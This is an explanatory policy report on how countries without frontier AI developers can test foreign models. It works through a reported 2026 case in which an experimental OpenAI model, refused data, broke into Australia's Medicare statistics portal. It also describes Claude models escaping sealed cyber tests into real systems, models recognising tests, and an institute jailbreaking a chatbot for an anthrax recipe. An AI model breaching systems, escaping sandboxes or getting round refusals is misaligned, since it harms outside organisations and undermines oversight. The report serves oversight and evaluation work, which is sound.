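# How host countries can test foreign-developed AI systems for safety

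## Why a local office does not give a country control over the model

A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable AI models, which people use almost everywhere. Governments elsewhere have to decide how far hospitals, banks and ministries may rely on systems that a foreign company designed, trained and checked. Some have begun testing the systems themselves, but they depend on the developers for much of what the testing requires.

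A *host country* has a foreign AI developer's office, subsidiary, data centre or large customer base, but does not control how the developer builds its models. Australia is a host country for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The *home country* is where the developer has its headquarters, and that country's government can direct or restrict the company most directly. OpenAI's home country is the United States. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as the strongest models behind ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude.

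*Independent evaluation* means testing of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards by people whom the developer neither employs nor directs. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to prevent misuse. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) does independent evaluation when it runs its own tests on a company's model, whereas OpenAI does an internal review when it searches its own records for misconduct by its models. AISI is an example of an *AI safety institute*, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. Australia also has one, but it had little part in the events of 2026 and learned of them late.

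### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was working on a question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI sets its models many such tasks in training to teach them to find and interpret published statistics. The model was for internal use only, and OpenAI ran it without the full safeguards of its public products, according to the statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

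While looking for the figure, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme, published aggregate data. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November, puts the intrusion between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. The model read internal files and wrote to the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model reached patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported.

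OpenAI did not detect the Medicare intrusion when it happened. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, using an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the message until the following afternoon, and it took nine days for the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute to learn of the intrusion.

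About twelve weeks passed between the intrusion and the notice. OpenAI did not document what its model had done until nearly eight weeks after the intrusion, and it then waited about four more weeks to give notice. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI had waited those four weeks because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to anyone affected. He said the company now thought it better to inform people even with partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email.

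Australia could have found part of this alone. The flaw was in its own server, and Services Australia staff confirmed it within five days of the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would look at why its systems had failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). But even perfect server logs would have shown only that somebody had got in. The facts that made this an AI safety matter were in OpenAI's records: that the intruder was a model in a training run, what task it had, which safeguards it lacked, and what else it had tried. The government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September (KBIA, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026).

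Most of what went wrong after June was a problem of incident reporting. A duty to notify the right authority within days of discovering an incident would have prevented most of the four weeks' silence, without requiring access to the model or skilled testers. It could not have shortened the period before OpenAI knew about the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

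Testing can help answer an earlier question, whether a model that is refused something will look for a way around the refusal. An evaluator can study this without harming anyone by building a copy of a statistics portal, withholding one figure and recording what the model does. But a national institute with permission to test every OpenAI model shortly before its public release would have missed this one, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Testing could have given warning only if it had covered models used inside the company, or if a related model due for release had shown the same tendency.

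### What the subsidiary does and what stays with the parent

OpenAI had announced its Sydney office ten months before the breach. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR, 2026) released the company's correspondence with the government under freedom-of-information law. These documents give some idea of what such an office is for. One press release describes a local team working with "business, government and institutions". Much of the legible correspondence is about ministers' quotes for press releases, the running order of a launch event and a meeting at an AI summit in India.

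The wider programme is also commercial. The announcement of *OpenAI for Australia* (OpenAI, 2025) lists a data-centre partnership in western Sydney with the Australian company NEXTDC, AI training for more than 1.2 million workers and small businesses, and credits of up to US$15,000 for start-ups. It includes safety as a workshop topic for the start-ups. It gives Australia no role in testing OpenAI's models or deciding when to release them.

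Some subsidiaries do research as well as sales and policy work, but the parent company usually holds the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model and that anyone needs in order to run it. The parent also usually carries out the training, decides what to release and when, and keeps the logs of what its models did. The Medicare case shows why the logs matter. In the week before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI said it was using its own AI models to help review about 50 petabytes of data for such events, on some 7,000 dedicated processors and at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. By early October, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A host government cannot repeat that search, and the staff of a local office could hardly do it without the parent's systems.

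A local presence also did not guarantee a working line of communication. OpenAI's representatives had been in touch with the industry department for a year, but the security team still sent the notice of the breach to a public inbox at a different agency.

A host government can reach people, premises and contracts through the subsidiary. It can apply local law to what the company sells on its territory, decline to buy the product for public services, and call witnesses. The power to call witnesses has limits. Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Kwon flew from the United States to Sydney to apologise, while Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. A government can also investigate crimes, and Australia is considering whether the intrusion was one. But an order served on a Sydney office can obtain only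 what that office holds or what the parent company is willing to send.

A host country's strongest threat is to exclude a company from its market, but that would have done little here. The model that entered the Medicare portal was not on sale anywhere, and OpenAI ran it for its own purposes. It reached the government's server over the open internet, which it could have done even if OpenAI had never had any Australian customers.

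### Middle powers, and the awkward case of Britain

The working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer at present, and so cannot regulate a model's creation. Its market, regional influence or regulatory activity still gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. The definition does not depend on wealth, so Kenya and Nigeria qualify along with Japan, Germany and Australia.

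Under the paper's definition, a jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at the frontier by 30 July 2026. The frontier threshold, taken from California's Senate Bill 53, is more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada come close, but published estimates put both companies below it.

The United Kingdom is among the twenty, but it would drop out if Google DeepMind counted as a developer in its own right rather than as part of its American parent, Alphabet. DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, and many of the people who shape a frontier model's capabilities work there. The British government can meet and recruit these people, and British law applies to their work, but the government does not own the model or make the final decision on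 its release. British experience of testing foreign models is therefore an imperfect guide for a country where foreign AI companies employ mainly salespeople and policy staff.

### Whether a host country should test at all

Some risks depend on local conditions, which is one reason to test at home. The weakness in the Medicare portal was specific to an ageing Australian system, and a laboratory in California has little reason to replicate it. A model that reliably refuses a dangerous request in English may also be less reliable in Hausa or Swahili, and the governments of Nigeria and Kenya have more reason to check than a company for which those are small markets.

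National security is another reason. A tester may need to know state secrets to judge whether a model gives real help to someone planning an attack. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site in about 2024, only government bodies cleared to handle sensitive information may be able to carry out some of these evaluations. A foreign company cannot do that work for the host, and an allied government can do it only for the threats it knows about.

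A host country also needs to check what companies claim, and the Medicare correspondence is a small example. In an email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), came out on 28 September and, in the text that IT-Online reproduced, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime. Either way, the Australian government could compare the two accounts with its own server's records but had no independent access to the records of the run. Anthropic likewise assured the committee that it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. That may well be true, but the committee had to take it on trust.

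The main argument against national testing is that it duplicates work that richer bodies already do better. Public institutes compete with very well-funded companies for the same engineers, and *AI Safety Institutes* acknowledges that not every country has the money or expertise to evaluate the latest systems. If ten governments each run the same general test of programming skill on the same model, the last nine will learn little. The essay suggests that countries could divide the work by region or subject. The argument seems right for general tests, but it is much weaker for tests of a country's own languages, infrastructure and threats, because nobody else is likely to run them. A small institute might reasonably put most of its effort into those tests and rely on others for the rest, provided that the others share their results.

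Anton Leicht, whose views Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that middle powers were never going to constrain frontier development through domestic rules and should concentrate on how their own societies deploy the models. He may be right that these countries have little leverage, but deploying the models is itself a reason to test them. A ministry deciding whether an AI agent may handle benefit claims needs to know how that agent behaves when a system refuses its request.

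A country that decides to test needs four things. The first is deep enough access to the model for the question being tested. The Medicare case suggests that access to finished products is too shallow for some questions. The second is people who can run the tests and read a developer's technical account critically, with the computing to support them. The third is a method sound enough that a result, good or bad, is evidence of how the model will behave in use. The fourth is a lasting right to test that survives policy changes at the company or in its home country. Few countries have that right. Among the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues covered, they found none outside the European Union that places a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

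## What access evaluators need, from public use to a desk inside the company

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice in Swahili, but finding out why an experimental model broke into a statistics server requires the records of its training run. There are several levels of access in between, and each deeper level exposes more of what the developer wants to protect.

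*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, divides access into three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model prompts and see its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model arrives at them, and white-box access gives access to the weights, the training data and the full documentation. Developers often grant the parts of a level separately, so a government deciding what to ask for needs finer categories.

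### The product, with and without its safeguards

An evaluator with an ordinary account tests the product citizens use, including the model's safeguards and standing instructions. This access is enough to answer many of a host country's own questions, such as how the model behaves in local languages or on copies of local systems. It poses little risk to the developer because customers already have the same access, although customers can abuse it. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have sent OpenAI's models huge numbers of automated queries and used the answers to train its own models, a technique called distillation.

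An evaluator with an ordinary account cannot see what a model could do without its safeguards. If the model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the evaluator does not learn whether the model knows how, and often cannot tell whether the model itself or a separate filter stopped the answer. Hurel and colleagues also cite earlier research arguing that evaluators who see only outputs may misjudge what caused them. Testing through an ordinary account also cannot begin until the model is on sale.

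With access before release, evaluators can run the same tests while the developer still has time to act on the results. They usually connect through a programming interface (API), which lets their software send thousands of prompts to the developer's servers. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported outside tests on early checkpoints, versions of a model saved during its development. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. It named the American and British institutes among the bodies it had worked with.

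Such tests still cover only models headed for public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo specialises in detecting models that covertly work against their developers. It was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the Medicare case supports the point about internal use.

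The main new risk to the developer is that somebody else will use the tester's connection. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day of its limited release, through access the company had given to an outside contractor.

To measure what a model can do, evaluators need a version that does not refuse requests. They can then find out how much it would help someone who stole it or found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round its safety training. This doesn't measure how easily an attacker could steal or jailbreak the model, so evaluators also have to attack the finished product. For a case like Medicare, the version with reduced safeguards is also the more realistic one to test.

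Such versions can do harm during the test itself. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Claude models got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests onto the open internet and entered outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic states in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that the incidents took place in third parties' environments. It has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. A national institute with a badly sealed test network could cause a similar incident.

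### The model's reasoning and internals

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but public products often show only a summary of it. The raw text may show whether a model that got around a refusal had noticed that the data were private, considered stopping, or guessed that it was being tested. Evaluators can also use output probabilities, which are the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next piece of text as it writes. A refusal with a probability of 99 per cent looks the same on the screen as one with 55 per cent, but a user who repeats the request will soon get past the second.

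The written reasoning may be incomplete, since a model could act on considerations it never writes down. One question Apollo Research is studying at OpenAI is whether reasoning about subverting the company's controls would be detectable, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Developers also guard raw reasoning and probabilities because both make distillation easier. A competitor can learn more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. Still, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, see the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models in early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

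Evaluators can examine a model more deeply by recording its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They can search these for a pattern that appears when the model identifies its situation as a test, even if its output doesn't mention this. Detecting such a pattern matters at every other level of access too, because test results don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use if it behaves well only in tests. With permission to alter the weights, evaluators can also retrain the model on a few examples to see how easily its safety training can be undone. However, researchers still disagree about what many activation patterns mean, and even a perfect understanding of the model would not show how the company uses it or whether anybody responds to the alarms.

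At this level of access, the developer risks having the whole model leaked or stolen. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as a high risk for theft and accidental exposure. They consider the ability to change the internals even more dangerous, because an intruder could plant a hidden flaw that affects everyone who later uses the model. The developer can avoid handing over the weights by running the evaluator's code on its own machines and returning only the measurements.

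### Training records and models in internal use

The records that could explain the Medicare intrusion include a description of what the training rewarded, a transcript of the run, and the monitoring system's alerts. An evaluator could use these to investigate whether the training rewarded the model for getting a figure by any method, how often the model tried a forbidden one, and why nobody noticed for weeks.

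METR has received some evidence of this kind from Anthropic. For a review in 2025, METR saw internal documents, got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 drew on internal test suites, monitoring for signs that research was accelerating, and a survey of how the company used its own models. Anthropic published only summaries of the results, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. Readers therefore could not check METR's opinion against the full results.

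Evaluators with permission to see everything may still lack the time to read it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators themselves said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Evaluators at this level also depend on the company to have kept the right records and to supply them all.

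These records are effectively the developer's recipe for the model. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as a high risk for what they call capability reconstruction, in which a competitor or a foreign state learns enough about the process to build a similar model without stealing the weights. The records may also contain customers' data, and a court may want to see them. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such lawsuits give a company another reason to limit who reads its logs.

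### Delivering access across a border

Hurel and colleagues drew their advice on secure access mainly from three online workshops in late 2025. They consulted 39 experts in all, some of them from AI companies, and Google funded the project. They describe their risk ratings as indicative. Their report covers how to keep access secure, and they say they do not try to define how much access is enough for a good evaluation.

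The simplest arrangement is a controlled interface. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the tester gets an account that covers only the agreed task, requires a hardware key to log in and expires on a set date. The developer logs the sessions and reviews them for signs of distillation. Testers can work from anywhere and can see the model's raw reasoning and probabilities as well as its answers. But their access depends on a connection to a foreign country. Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, told the parliamentary inquiry that ASD could use the most advanced models but that this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'*.

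For tests that involve the weights, Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves (isolated parts of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read) and environments from which nobody can export data. A developer could set up such an environment as a locked room in the host country with no internet connection, but it would then have to send the weights abroad and trust the building's security.

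Testing on the developer's premises avoids that. Evaluators travel to the company, work on its machines and leave the data there. This is expensive for a small institute and awkward for anyone who needs to bring classified material. Wherever the testing takes place, Hurel and colleagues would have developers screen the evaluator's staff, and would require a security assessment of the evaluator before it gets access.

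Their report covers private evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government testers. Its technical advice applies to government testers almost unchanged, because a password stolen from a ministry does as much damage as one stolen from a nonprofit. Governments also have the advantage of already running secure buildings and clearing staff for secret work, though a foreign developer doesn't have to accept their clearances.

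The monitoring is harder to carry over to government testing. If the developer reviews every prompt, a government that tests whether a model can exploit a weakness in its power grid reveals that weakness to a foreign company. The problem is greatest for tests that draw on state secrets, the tests a government has most reason to run itself. Hurel and colleagues list confidential inference, in which the operator of the hardware cannot see what the model is processing, as a way to protect the model from theft. A government might also want it to keep its test questions hidden from the developer.

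The contracts would also need changes. Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators who discover a dangerous capability should have to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours. A government might prefer to warn its own hospitals first, or to let its intelligence services use the discovery. Developers have reason to worry about intelligence use. The report names state-sponsored groups among the main threats in nearly every category of deliberate attack, and the ASD, which would like early access to new models, is itself an intelligence agency. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats government access separately from access by independent evaluators, whose purpose is assurance. A host government that wants the same terms as an independent evaluator could start by promising in writing that its testers will report flaws so they can be fixed, and will not keep them to exploit.

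### Models that anyone can test

A government can test an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, without anyone's permission. Its institute can download the model, keep the copy permanently, read its activations, retrain it, and ask it classified questions on a machine with no outside connection. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations, with "no company involvement" recorded for tests of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen and "partnership" for tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

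AISI estimated in December 2025 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four to eight months, according to techUK, a British trade association. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, the company said the model was three to six months behind the leading ones. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to make the gap look small, and neither estimate covers models released since April.

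If the gap is still of that order, tests of the best open model give a host country a rough idea of what closed models could do about half a year earlier, and probably a minimum for what they can do now. Its staff can also use open models to practise the methods they hope to use on closed ones. They will learn much less about how a particular closed model behaves. A tendency to look for a way round a refusal may come from one company's training tasks, and other companies train their models on different tasks. An open model also lacks the filters, account checks and monitoring that a closed service adds. Published weights usually come without the training records, so an evaluator who has the full weights may still not know what the training rewarded.

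Open models also need testing for their own sake, because anyone can retrain them to remove the safeguards and no company can withdraw them after release. The maker of WormGPT, a 2023 tool for writing malware and fraudulent emails, built it on the open model GPT-J.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert placed within a developer, with nearly the same access to systems and activities as an employee. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to admitting such evaluators, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

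On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. METR publishes its own findings, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

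So far only METR has these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access than METR but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

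Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners and their practices have been examined for decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

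OpenAI's version is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, named four assessors. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months to study whether training encourages models to subvert their controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and may set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

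Altman had promised employee-level access, but Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

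In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the work, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. He seems right based on the published terms, because assessors who may talk only to listed colleagues will have trouble discovering problems that the company does not already know about.

### Secrets and security

Some of the restrictions address a real problem, since a detail of how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and the evidence for a safety finding. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were concerned about revealing such secrets.

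The agreements deal with this mostly through rules on disclosure. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learned from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. These rules protect secrets fairly well and let readers know that something is missing, but readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement of how much it mattered.

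Developers can also fairly say that each additional person with internal access gives intruders another account to steal. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts developers' own security at a level designed to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and too low to stop the most capable states. Six screened people on company computers probably add little to the risk that the company's own workforce already creates.

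### Who appoints the evaluators, and whom they tell

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though the companies provide access and free use of their models. By contrast, Anthropic pays directly for the work of Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reported. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

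These arrangements are private agreements with the companies, and their main public product is a published report. By contrast, the Australian parliamentary committee recommended in a letter to Albanese on 12 October that the government place independent experts within leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The experts would have access to company systems and a duty to report their findings to the government, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relayed ABC News' reporting. This is closer to bank supervision than Anthropic's own scheme is, because the examiners would answer to the state. Neither account of the letter specifies who would pay the experts or how closely their access would match that of METR's staff at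 Anthropic.

In the Medicare case, such an expert could have told Canberra about the intrusion as soon as OpenAI's security team documented it, which would have saved about four weeks. To tell Canberra any earlier, the expert would have had to find the intrusion in OpenAI's enormous archive.

The arrangement would become unwieldy if other countries copied it. If twenty middle powers each sent six experts, every large developer would host 120 outsiders answering to twenty governments. An Australian expert who came across an attack on a German server would need to know whether to tell the German government, the US government or only their own. A shared team would be more practical, but its members would need agreed rules on what to tell each government and when.

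It is also unclear whether developers could admit foreign nationals. A paper on socialcyber.co reports that in 2026 American export controls required Anthropic to restrict two of its models to US nationals, and that the company disabled them for all customers because it could not do so. Such a restriction would apply to a foreign evaluator even in the developer's own office. Australia could instead engage an American nonprofit to report to it. That would avoid the nationality problem, but the Australian government would probably be reluctant to give the nonprofit's team secret information about Australia's weaknesses.

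## Staff, money and computing for a national testing body

A government that will not trust a foreign nonprofit with its secrets has to employ its own testers. Britain has put more into this than almost any other country, and its AI Security Institute has about £66m a year and more than 100 technical staff. Few host countries are likely to match that, so most will have to work out how much of the work they can borrow from others and how many people they need for the rest.

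### What a test requires

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model could break into a hospital's network. A machine-learning engineer connects the model to the tools a hacker would use and writes software that runs the attempt several hundred times. A cyber-security specialist builds a realistic copy of the network and judges whether attacks that succeed on it would also work against a defended network. Someone also has to keep the copy disconnected from the internet. If the copy reproduces an actual hospital's weaknesses, everyone who works on it needs a security clearance, and the machines have to be kept in a secure building.

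Tests in biology and chemistry need different specialists. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which carries New York Times reporting from May 2026, describes four AISI experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. An engineer can write that algorithm, but only someone who knows the biology can tell whether the recipe would work or contains a mistake that makes it much less dangerous than it looks.

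The AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits for these specialisms separately. In October 2026, its *Current openings* listed posts in cyber and autonomous systems, chemistry and biology, human influence (the use of AI to change people's views), alignment (whether a system behaves as its makers intend) and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A core technology team was also recruiting.

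How much computing an institute needs depends on the model. When the model is closed, the developer's servers do most of the computing, so the institute mainly needs an account with a high usage limit. It needs powerful processors of its own to run or retrain open-weight models, or to put secret questions to a model without sending them abroad. Through two national programmes, AISI has priority access to computing worth more than £1.5bn. Other researchers also use these machines, so a country with a public supercomputer could make a similar arrangement without buying new ones.

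### What an institute can borrow

Software is the easiest part. The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes many of its evaluation tools, including Inspect, a framework that lets testers write a test once and run it on many models. It has also released Transect, which it says helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did, find the parts that need a closer look, and check their interpretation against the transcript. A new institute that starts with these tools can skip months of engineering.

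The content of the tests is harder to borrow. Developers can train their models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and a high score then means little. Institutes can lend each other private questions, but each country has to build the test copies of its own systems. Test environments also need constant attention. Even AISI, which is well funded, has not finished securing its evaluations. Its update of 1 October 2026 covers recent security changes "and the work that remains".

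Security-cleared staff are the hardest resource to borrow. A university can lend a biologist and a cloud company can rent out processors, but a government has to vet people itself before they see its secrets, and it will rarely clear another country's employees to see all of them. Borrowed software also needs someone who understands it well enough to repair it when it stops working with a new kind of model.

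### What three governments provide

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It receives about $10m in 2026, according to The Indian Express and *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint. AISI's £66m, about $88m at The Indian Express's exchange rate, is nearly nine times as much.

| Body | Money and staff | Legal position | Task |
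|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66m a year; more than 100 technical staff | Part of a ministry; no statutory power to demand a model | Tests models before and after release; researches risks and remedies |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $10m in 2026 | Part of the national standards agency | Works on testing and standards, including standards for AI agents |
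| Australian AI Safety Institute | Information Age's account of the new plan gives no figures | Part of the industry department; government plans legislation for 2027 | Would carry out independent safety assessments of models |

Some sources give larger sums for AISI, but these cover several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240m from the government's 2025 spending plans. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120m in October 2026, without saying over how many years. The annual figure is safer to compare, although it may now be out of date.

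In a statement published by the UK Parliament, the government says AISI will test AI models "wherever they come from, open or closed". But the institute has no statutory authority to make companies hand over models before release, as Charlie Maynard, a member of Parliament, pointed out at a hearing in July 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that companies gave Britain access because of the capability it had built, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). If he is right, a country has to hire good testers before it can expect good access. That would make hiring harder for a new institute, because good testers will want to know which models they will get to test.

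AISI is also a directorate within a ministry, so ministers can move or shrink it without passing a law. The organisation around it has already changed. AISI describes itself as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, addressed Narayan as a minister in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

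Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes. Countries' legal approaches to AI vary considerably. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026, Japan has guidelines for business and a law to promote AI, and Singapore has set up a trial scheme for evaluating generative AI. Makers of general-purpose models have had legal duties in the European Union since August 2025.

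### What the 2026 country assessment measures

These examples of national rules come from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), which assesses how prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published it in November. Several of its writers work for the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and China is one of the 24 countries, so they had a stake in the result.

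The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public documents, with a cut-off of 31 August 2026. They used the answers to grade each country on 22 indicators, from S, the highest, through A, B and C to D. An S or an A means the country has "relatively stable arrangements". The researchers did not publish overall scores or rank the countries.

Four of the indicators concern technical safety and evaluation. Eleven of the 24 countries have relatively stable arrangements for safety research, and fewer than 40 per cent have them for red teaming, tests of whole systems and safety audits. Only five have them for controls on deployment, such as the power to suspend a system. The fourth indicator covers test questions and datasets. In this group, 34 per cent of the grades are S or A, compared with 51 per cent for laws, regulators and other institutions, so governments have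 apparently found it easier to set up bodies than to get models tested.

The grading criteria limit what one can conclude from the grades. A country earns an A for red teaming if its institutions have published results from attacking a specific model and from testing a whole system or agent. One report of each kind would be enough. Companies' own safety reports count as sources, so the testing need not be independent.

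None of the 130 questions covers how many testers a country employs or how much computing they have. The assessment records whether dedicated money for safety research exists, so AISI's £66m a year would get the same "yes" as a small grant programme. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. The assessment is a reasonable guide to which functions exist on paper or have produced a published result, but a minister couldn't use it to judge whether the national institute could cope with testing the next important model.

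### Recruiting against the companies

Pay is the obvious difficulty in hiring. OpenAI advertised a safety research post in 2026 at $295,000 to $445,000 (roughly £220,000 to £330,000), according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a senior post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at £96,000 to £115,000. The bottom of OpenAI's range is nearly twice the top of the Turing Institute's.

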